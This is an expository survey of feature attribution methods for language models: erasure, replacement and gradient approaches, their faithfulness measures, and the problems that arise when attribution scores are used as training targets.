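# Erasure, replacement and gradient attribution in language models, and their use as training targets

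## What feature attribution measures and what a training target is

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining a single output of a trained model. In language models, these techniques score each piece of the input text by how much it contributed to the output. Practitioners use the scores to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, or to trace a false statement in a summary back to a passage of the source document. Some researchers also train models on the scores. However, different methods often give different scores for the same sentence, and there are no known correct scores to check them against.

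Most direct comparisons of attribution methods date from 2020 to 2022 and used classifiers about the size of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that Google released in 2018. Work from 2025 and 2026 also covers text generators, where it is less clear what a score refers to.

### From a sentence to a score for each word

Suppose a network trained to label film reviews as positive or negative receives the review "Dull plot but superb acting". (All numbers for this review are invented.) Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works on. A common word is usually one token and a rare word may be several; we assume this review has five. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned during training. In the standard BERT model, each list has 768 numbers. The network computes only with these lists and produces a logit for each label,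 a raw score that can take any value. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+e^{0}) \approx 0.90$, so the model assigns a probability of about 90% to "positive".

A gradient contains one derivative for each number in each embedding. The derivative is the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if that number changed very slightly. A token with a 768-number embedding therefore has 768 derivatives, which have to be combined into one score. One option is to add them up. Another, input-times-gradient, multiplies each derivative by its embedding value and then adds the products. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as an approximation that assumes an infinitesimal change to the input. For a toy embedding of (0.5, −1) with derivatives of (2, 0.5), the same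 gradient gives a plain sum of 2.5 and an input-times-gradient score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The three main families treat the word "superb" as follows:

- Erasure-based attribution deletes "superb" or blanks it out and records how far the output falls.
- Replacement-based attribution swaps "superb" for words that could plausibly stand in its place, such as "solid" or "terrible", and records the average change.
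- Gradient-based attribution leaves the review intact and computes from the derivatives how strongly the output responds to the embedding of "superb".

The simplest erasure method is leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time. LIME removes many random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) classifies linear approximations separately, but LIME fits best under erasure because it gets its data by removing words.

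### Which number the scores explain

An analyst can attribute a model's output as a logit, a probability or a log-probability, and the choice changes how the tokens rank. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, with 120 questions from a public dataset. The test used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. The Spearman correlation between token rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

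The last figure looks odd because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At a single point, their gradients rank the tokens identically, since the derivative of $p$ is $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, and the factor $p$ is the same for every token. Along a path, $p$ changes from step to step, so the two averaged gradients weight the steps differently and can rank the tokens differently.

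Attributions are also harder to interpret for text generators than for classifiers, because a generator appends each token it produces to its own input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" may put most of its weight on "Le chien est", which does help to predict the next word, but a reader who wants to know where the meaning came from is looking for "black". In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content. Concluding from such results that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The same ambiguity will arise in other settings because generators take their own output as input, but the percentages may not carry over, since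 they come from short answers by one model and a single attribution method.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is plausible if it matches what people consider important, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model relied on. Suppose a classifier has learned to label every review containing "but" as positive. If a review contains both "but" and "superb", an attribution that ranks "superb" highest would be plausible but unfaithful.

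Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may then be the worst case. They also reject testing an explanation by whether it helps people do a task. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

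Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be perfectly faithful, and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgement. They also argued that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell which words the model relied on would not need the explanation. This matters for training because a human rationale (the tokens an annotator marks as the reason for a label) is a standard of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

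### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Since nobody can observe directly what a model relied on, researchers test attributions by intervening on the input. The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales. Write $m(x)_j$ for the model's confidence in its predicted label $j$ on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then

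$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better.

The model's confidence on the full review is 0.90. Suppose an attribution ranks "superb" first. The confidence is 0.35 without "superb" and 0.84 with "superb" alone, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, both good. Another attribution ranks "plot" first. The confidence is 0.88 without "plot" and 0.52 with "plot" alone, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.38, both poor. Values can also be negative. If the confidence rises to 0.97 without "dull", an attribution that ranks "dull" first gets a comprehensiveness of −0.07,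 even though "dull" clearly affected the output.

The number of tokens that count as "top" is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. "Attention" here means the weights the network itself uses to combine its tokens. Agreement with human rationales is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

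| Source of the scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME does best on both faithfulness measures, but it agrees with the human annotators barely more than random scores do. Its lead may partly reflect a shared method, because LIME removes words to compute its scores and both measures remove words to grade them. For leave-one-out with a single top token, the two procedures are the same, since leave-one-out picks the token whose removal lowers confidence most and comprehensiveness is the size of that drop.

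The measures are still in common use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how pruning attention layers affects large language models, applies both to LIME and to Kernel SHAP, another method that perturbs the input. Other tests of faithfulness exist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the existing tests as not equivalent. Because each test rests on its own assumptions, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem.

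### What takes the place of a removed word

The formula $x \setminus r$ hides a decision. When "superb" goes, something has to happen at its position, and the rule for what happens there is the replace function. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put this rule into the definitions of both measures and compared five versions of it:

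- cut the token out, which leaves "Dull plot but acting"
- put a special mask symbol in its place
- set its embedding to a vector of zeros
- keep the token but block the network's attention to it
- average the model's predictions over substitutes that a language model proposes

The choice of replace function can change a score considerably. Deleting "superb" lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.35, a fall of 0.55. If a language model instead proposes "fine", "solid" and "terrible" with equal probability, and the classifier's confidence is 0.80, 0.82 and 0.06 respectively, the average is 0.56 and the fall is only 0.34. Gradient methods do not avoid this choice entirely, because integrated gradients needs a baseline input, and grading any gradient method by comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires a replace function.

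Many of these altered inputs are out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the model's training data. A sentiment classifier trained on whole reviews has never processed one in which 95% of the words are mask symbols, yet Hase and colleagues use inputs that sparse to compute sufficiency. The classifier's confidence on such an input may depend more on how unfamiliar the input is than on the missing evidence. One response is to train the model on erased inputs until they are familiar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition, so an attribution counts as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way.

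### Three ways an attribution becomes a training target

Training on erased inputs changes the inputs the model learns from, but it does not make the attribution itself a training target. Three other practices do, and papers use similar language for all of them.

In explanation regularisation, training pushes the attribution towards a human rationale. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

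$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises the distance between the attribution and the annotator's highlights. The second term's weight is $\lambda$. If an annotator marked only "superb" and the attribution favours "plot", the second term is large even if the model predicts the correct label. The attribution method used in the second term is called guided, and all others are non-guided. Training can improve the guided method's score without improving the others. When Ferreira and colleagues guided the attention weights of a classifier's top layer, agreement between those weights and human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. Agreement for DecompX, a non-guided method that tracks information through all the layers, went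 from 58.5 to 58.4.

Another training target is the faithfulness score itself, which can be improved without human annotators by raising comprehensiveness or lowering sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure designed to game both measures. On a dataset of clinical-trial articles, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly assigned attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1, a measure of task performance, stayed at 58.2. Because the attribution scores were random, the increase cannot mean that they became better explanations.

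An attribution can also supply labels for training a model to explain itself in words. The label might be the single most important word, or a removal label, which records whether the model's answer changes when a piece of its input is removed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained Tulu-2, an open chat model, on one-word explanations constructed to fit the model's own predictions. In most settings, the model's explanations became more faithful. Training on the correct answers to the underlying tasks often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 points or reduced it, so the gains came from training on the explanations.

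### The dispute

The families often rank the same words differently. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compares rankings on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.29 on single sentences from film reviews and 0.11 on longer reviews. A tau of 0.11 means the two methods agreed on which of two words mattered more only about 55% of the time. Methods within a family can differ just as much. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both work from gradients, but the tau between them was 0.05 on the single sentences. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found that the overlap between six methods also depended on how many top words they compared. They cite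 two earlier studies with opposite conclusions about whether gradient or perturbation methods agree better with people.

The standard measures also don't always reveal which method is at fault. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on random strings with random labels, so that no position in the string could carry information. The plain gradient still favoured certain positions heavily, more than any other method in most of their tests. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because a model that has learned nothing barely changes its confidence whichever token is removed. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a clearly biased method can score the same as the others.

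The disagreement gets worse once a score becomes a training target. A rough attribution can be good enough for inspecting a finished model, because the score doesn't change the model. The same attribution method can be a poor training target, because training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and there may be easier ways to do that than changing which words the model relies on.

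## The case for gradients

The usual argument for gradients is that a plain gradient needs no replace function, because it is computed from the original review. It takes about one backward pass, which applies the chain rule at each layer from the output back to the input. That pass covers every word, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for each word. Software can usually differentiate the gradient again, so ordinary training methods can minimise a loss that includes an attribution. However, the analyst needs the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

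Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) tried to prove in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that gradients are the right scores for a differentiable classifier with continuous inputs. They call an attribution locally faithful in sign if slightly increasing a feature with a positive score raises the output, and slightly increasing one with a negative score lowers it. The gradient meets this condition, and they prove that any other method with similar guarantees must agree with it on signs. They then require the change in output to be proportional to the score. Any method that satisfies this either matches the gradient or uses a worse approximation of the classifier. LIME, for example, estimates its linear model from random samples, while the gradient gives the linear approximation at the input without sampling noise.

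The proof covers only small changes. In one of their examples, a detector that flags values far from zero outputs $\phi(x^2)$, where $\phi$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is 0.56 at $x = -0.5$, 0.50 at $x = 0$ and 0.73 at $x = 1$. Raising $x$ lowers the output and then increases it, so no single sign describes the effect of $x$ over the whole range. Removing "superb" from a review is a large change, so the theorem gives little information about its effect.

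Potyka and colleagues accept this limit. They say the gradients others had reported for text were noisy because words are discrete, and they suggest LIME as the natural extension of gradients to discrete features. They also point out that a model's output sometimes changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs. A faithful attribution should then change sharply too, so unstable scores don't always mean the method is flawed.

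### From many derivatives to one score

Write $F$ for the model's output and $e_{ij}$ for the $j$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. Besides the plain sum, plain gradient saliency can use the L2 norm of a token's derivatives, which is the length of the vector they form. With gradient times input, that makes three formulas:

$$\text{sum}_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}} \qquad \text{norm}_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}}\right)^2} \qquad \text{gradient times input}_i = \sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

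The choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented two-number embeddings show:

| Token | Embedding | Derivatives | Sum | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1, −0.5) | (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | 4.5 |
| plot | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | −0.5 |

The plain sum is hard to justify because it measures how the output changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same tiny amount, which is an arbitrary direction. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which any small move of the embedding could change the output. It's never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, add up the squared derivatives, which ranks tokens in the same order as the L2 norm. They also square the products in gradient times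 input, which discards their signs.

Gradient times input has a clearer rationale. People who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and in a deep network the gradient plays the role of the coefficients. If a model is exactly linear in its embeddings, gradient times input equals the drop in output when the token's embedding is erased by setting it to zero. The gradient and erasure families therefore disagree only because networks are nonlinear.

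### Saturation and integrated gradients

Nonlinearity can make both of these gradient methods miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. But erasing the feature by setting it to a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives the feature a score of 1. This problem is called saturation, and a classifier that is already certain about a glowing review may behave the same way.

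Integrated gradients handles this case. With a straight line as the path from baseline $x'$ to input $x$, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by $2 - 0$ gives 1, the same as the effect of removal. Real networks have no such simple formula, so software averages the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at 20 to 300.

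The scores also satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of the gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Adding up these rates from baseline to input gives the total change. If a classifier's confidence is 0.90 on a review and 0.50 on the baseline, the token scores add up to 0.40. This holds only if each token's score is the plain sum of the scores for its embedding dimensions. If the token scores are computed with an L2 norm, or by squaring as Zhang and colleagues do, their total is no longer guaranteed to equal the change in output.

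Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. It gives each feature 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

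"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defends integrated gradients with axioms, on the grounds that tests that run the network on out-of-distribution inputs are unreliable. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a nonzero score for a feature if changing it alone from its baseline value to its input value changes the output. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients satisfy implementation invariance but fail sensitivity in the saturated network. Integrated gradients satisfies both. It is also the only method that follows a single path and always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

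*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from several sets of axioms, which strengthens the case for it. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every such result assumes the class of methods and the path, so the axioms don't show that a straight line is the right path for text.

### Points between words, and the choice of baseline

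Integrated gradients computes gradients at points on a straight line from a baseline to the input, which brings back some of the problem that gradients were supposed to avoid. A point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but a point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "superb" doesn't correspond to any word. The network still produces an output there, though its training never included such an input. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a similar concern about Shapley–Shubik, which runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline, and for text it also applies to their own method.

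One reply is to replace the straight line with another path, since completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input. Discretised integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, moves each word through points close to the embeddings of real words. On the way from "superb" to the baseline, the path might pass near "good" and "fine". Each embedding is then closer to those the model was trained on. But the sentence as a whole may still make no sense, because all of its words move at once. A sum over a few large steps also satisfies completeness only approximately.

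Choosing a baseline is a separate difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding for text and advise checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero. That advice doesn't suit a classifier with two labels, where a neutral input should get a probability near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare text with DNA, where researchers can use a shuffled sequence as the reference, but a shuffled sentence may not be grammatical. The choice of baseline changes the score even in the saturated network with input 2. A baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0, which makes the feature look irrelevant. All three scores are correct for their baselines.

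For BERT-like models, a common choice is a baseline made of mask tokens. BERT learned during pretraining to predict the words hidden behind this token, so it treats the token as an unknown word, while a zero vector has no learned meaning. However, pretraining masked only a small share of the words in each passage, so a baseline made entirely of masks is still unlike the text BERT was trained on. Most text generators have no mask token. Averaging over many baselines, as expected gradients does, makes the result depend less on any one of them, but someone still has to choose the set.

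Zhang and colleagues' method, LAFA, avoids a baseline by averaging over texts similar to the input. It finds these texts in the model's training data, computes gradients for them as well as for the input, and raises a word's score if similar words had large gradients in them. In their example, the plain gradient misses the memory size in a computer's product description, and similar descriptions help to recover it. They argue that this stays faithful because the model was trained on the same texts. But if the model ignored the memory size in this description, a high score borrowed from other descriptions would be wrong.

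### Changing the backward pass for text generators

Researchers have adapted gradient methods to decoders, the type of network behind most current text generators, mainly by changing how the backward pass treats attention. An attention layer compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each available token. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1. The layer outputs $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$.

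**AttnLRP.** Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 as a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for attention. LRP starts with the output logit and passes shares of it backwards, layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in each layer add up to the logit. An efficient form, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses, is the input times a modified gradient:

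$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the tilde marks a gradient computed with altered rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. Computing this gradient still takes one backward pass.

At an activation function $g$, LRP passes the share back unchanged. In gradient form, this replaces the derivative $g'(u)$ with the ratio $g(u)/u$. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, the ratio at $u = 4$ is about 0.25, but the derivative is about 0.001, so the ordinary gradient nearly vanishes.

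Attention multiplies weights by values, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. It sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) objects that the rule for products violates implementation invariance. For example, if a network computes the product $abc$ as $(ab)c$, equal splitting gives half of the relevance to $c$ and a quarter to $a$. If it computes $a(bc)$, the shares of $a$ and $c$ swap, although the function is the same. The paper also identifies the softmax rule as a source of disagreement with leave-one-out.

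**GIM.** Gradient Interaction Modifications, which Edin and colleagues introduced in 2025, targets a different problem with softmax. Suppose two tokens carry the same information, with a value of 1 each, and a third has a value of 0. The two matching tokens get weights of almost 0.5 each, so the layer's output is about 1. The derivative of the output with respect to a token's comparison score is

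$$\lambda_i\Big(v_i - \sum_j \lambda_j v_j\Big)$$

For either matching token, the derivative is about $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. Leave-one-out fails too, because removing one of the tokens shifts its weight to the other. GIM computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights in the backward pass only. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the derivative becomes $0.4 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.08$, and both tokens get some credit. GIM also holds the normalisation factors fixed and scales down gradients where the network multiplies two quantities. The model's prediction doesn't change, but the result is no longer the model's true gradient, so the proofs about gradients don't automatically apply.

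**Grad-ELLM.** Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, stop the backward pass at the output of an attention layer. For each number $c$ in that output, they take the derivative $w_c$ of the next token's logit. The score of token $i$ is then

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

The derivatives measure which parts of the attention output matter to the logit, and $\lambda_i v_{ic}$ measures what each token contributed to those parts. If $w = (1, -2)$, $v_i = (3, 1)$ and $\lambda_i = 0.5$, the score is $0.5 \times (3 - 2) = 0.5$. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a word that counts against the prediction gets the same score as a word with no effect. The method adds scores over several layers. Huang and Chan choose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using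 the same faithfulness measures they report.

They also replace the softmax weights with query–key similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Softmax often puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, and the rescaling spreads credit more widely. Huang and Chan say this helps reveal unattended tokens that resemble the attended ones. That may make a heatmap more informative, but it's odd for a faithful attribution to credit those tokens, since the layer made little use of them.

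**HETA.** Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first derivatives are not enough. When software uses a gradient to predict the effect of masking words, the error depends on the curvature of the function, which the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes. HETA scores a token's influence on the target token $T$ as

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

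$M_i$ follows attention from token $i$ to the target and weights it by the size of the value vectors. A token with no path to the target scores zero. $S_i$ measures curvature around the token's embedding, and $I_i$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the token is masked. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ default to 0.5.

For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full Hessian would have more than four trillion entries. HETA multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s without building the full matrix. Software can compute these products by differentiating the gradient a second time.

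One of the paper's arguments for curvature is weaker than it looks. Its example is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ with input (0, 0) and baseline (−1, −1). The gradient and integrated gradients are both zero, although the output would rise if $x_1$ increased to 2.1. Integrated gradients divide up the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and here both outputs are 0. The second derivatives are also zero at both points, so the curvature term would miss the feature too. Curvature does help at a turning point, such as $x = 0$ in Potyka and colleagues' detector, where the gradient is zero and the second derivative is 0.5. But $S_i$ measures only the size of the curvature, so it doesn't show whether moving away from that point would raise or lower the output.

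The masking term also makes HETA lose a main advantage of gradients. HETA has to run the model on an altered input for every token, and someone has to choose whether to replace the token with a zero vector, an average embedding or a special symbol.

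## The case for removing words

HETA's masking term is already a form of erasure, and defenders of erasure think such a test is enough by itself. In their view, a word mattered if the output would have been different without it, so they test this by removing the word and running the model again. A gradient instead predicts the effect of slightly changing an embedding, which readers and users never do, though any of them can delete a word.

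Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Under this method, if two cases differ in only one circumstance and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. They show that 26 existing explanation methods apply the idea. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure and how they turn the measurements into scores.

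Erasure also works on any model that can be queried, since it needs outputs but no weights or derivatives. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) show why this is useful. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", but LIME did. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

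### One word at a time

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out to sentiment classifiers. Write $S$ for the model's loss on a sentence, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, and $S_{\neg w}$ for the loss after erasing word $w$. The importance of the word is the relative change:

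$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\neg w} - S}{S}$$

(The paper prints the numerator with its terms reversed, but its reported scores fit the order given here.) A word that occurs in several sentences gets the average of its scores.

Li and colleagues compared three models older than BERT: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network remembers, and an LSTM that reads in both directions. Erasing "greatest" scored 0.74 in the plain network, 5.59 in the LSTM and 9.46 in the bidirectional LSTM, and they concluded that the gates help a network focus on sentiment words. The gates may do this, but dividing by $S$ also inflates the scores of confident models. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5. If it falls by the same amount from 0.60, the score is about 0.3. Many later papers avoid this by using the drop in the model's confidence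 in its predicted label, without the division.

Negative scores were useful for finding errors. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, meaning that removing it reduced the loss by 83%. The network had presumably learned that "skip" appears in bad reviews. Finding such errors requires scoring words against the correct label, because a score for the predicted label would only show that "skip" supported the model's prediction.

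### Many words at once

Leave-one-out tests each word only while all the others are present. LIME's random subsets avoid that limit. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the words in the set $S$ remain. LIME's linear fit chooses a constant $\phi_0$ and a score $\phi_i$ for each word to minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ is largest for texts close to the original. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the cosine distance between the shortened text and the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as $D$ grows. They also limit the number of words with nonzero scores so that people can read the result.

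Kernel SHAP runs the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were a matter of guesswork, and asked which weights would guarantee certain properties. The scores should add up to the model's output, as they do under completeness. A feature that is absent from the input should score zero. And if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score should not fall. Only Shapley values, which come from the same averaging over orders as the Shapley–Shubik method, satisfy all of these. For a text of $M$ words, the regression that produces them is

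$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M}\ \sum_{0<|S|<M} \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,M\})$$

The fit must match the empty text and the full text exactly because the weight formula becomes infinite for both. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weights also produce recognisable scores. The choice of weights therefore determines what "importance" means.

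In a five-word review, a subset with one or four words gets a weight of 0.2, and a subset with two or three gets about 0.07. Kernel SHAP therefore gives the nearly empty review "plot" the same weight as the nearly complete "Dull plot but acting", while LIME gives more weight to the nearly complete one. An exact fit requires running the model on every subset, which takes 32 runs for five words and more than a million for 20, so in practice software samples the subsets.

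Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result also takes the replace function, and therefore the definition of $v(S)$, as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this definition as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley methods.

### When two words carry the same information

Suppose a model's output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Both words are present, so the output is 1. Remove either word and the output is still 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of 0, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

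For the Shapley values there are two orders to consider. If word 1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and word 2 adds nothing. If word 2 comes first, the credit goes the other way. The average is 0.5 each. The Kernel SHAP regression gets there too: the constraints require $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, the two one-word subsets each have a weight of 0.5, and the sum

$$0.5(1-\phi_1)^2 + 0.5(1-\phi_2)^2$$

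is smallest at $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.5$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives 0.5 each, because the output, $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, saturates halfway along the straight line to (1, 1).

Leave-one-out's zeros in this example correctly show that removing either word alone doesn't change the output. People often use the example against the method, but the mistake is to read the zeros as meaning that neither word mattered. A score of 0.5 can cause the opposite mistake, because a reader may expect the output to fall by half when one word is removed, and it doesn't fall at all. No linear model can fit this function, since the output is 1 with either word alone and also 1 with both. One alternative is to look for sets of words instead of scoring single words. Li and colleagues also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, and other methods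 search for the best subset to keep.

### ContextCite: removing sentences from a prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, brought the idea to text generators. Given a document, a question and the model's response, ContextCite scores each sentence of the document by how much it led the model to produce a chosen statement in the response. It works as follows:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random with probability 1/2.
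2. Compute the probability $p$ that the model now gives to the original statement, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear fit better.
3. Repeat, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a regression that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, although an ordinary regression needs at least as many data points as unknowns. Fewer were enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of ablations required grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement depends on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

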